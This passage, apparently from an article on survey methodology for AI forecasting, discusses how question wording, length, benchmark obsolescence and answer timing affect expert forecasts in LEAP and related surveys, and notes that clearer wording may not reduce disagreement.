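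The economists' survey had already made one of these changes. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice, and reminded participants to allow for both AI's progress and disagreement among the experts. The median economist in that survey gave the rapid scenario 10%, compared with 20% among LEAP's economists in February 2026. If LEAP was still using its original wording then, the wording could explain some of the difference. But the surveys also had different participants and dates, and the economists' survey displayed LEAP's earlier average of 22.3% for "rapid", which may have moved answers closer to that figure. Isolating the effect of the wording would require randomly assigning participants to different versions of the question.

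### Length, ageing and real disagreement

Nearly every improvement makes a question longer, and people misread long questions. LEAP's experts typically spent only about seven minutes on each question. titotal warns against assuming that respondents will read closely or know much about forecasting strategy. Writers should keep definitions that affect many people's answers in the question and move rare cases to a linked note. We don't know how long a question can get before extra detail does more harm than good.

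Precise criteria can also become outdated within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

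Relevant evidence on a later LEAP question appeared while the survey was still open. Panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The survey opened on April 20 with a baseline of 1.5 hours, and the groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Later respondents could have known about this result when they answered, so researchers should record when each person answers.

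A question stays useful for longer if forecasters give a number instead of a yes or no at one threshold, or if it specifies a replacement in case a test becomes too easy. LEAP's rules for FrontierMath specify who will decide the answer if models score above 90% and nobody publishes new results. ESPAI has made minor edits to task descriptions that had become inaccurate over time, which makes its results somewhat harder to compare between years.

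People can disagree almost as much as before even when everyone understands the question, as the skeptics and the concerned did in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Better wording can even increase disagreement. For example, a shared definition of AGI would probably widen the gap between the forecasts of LEAP's experts and those of the AI Futures Project.
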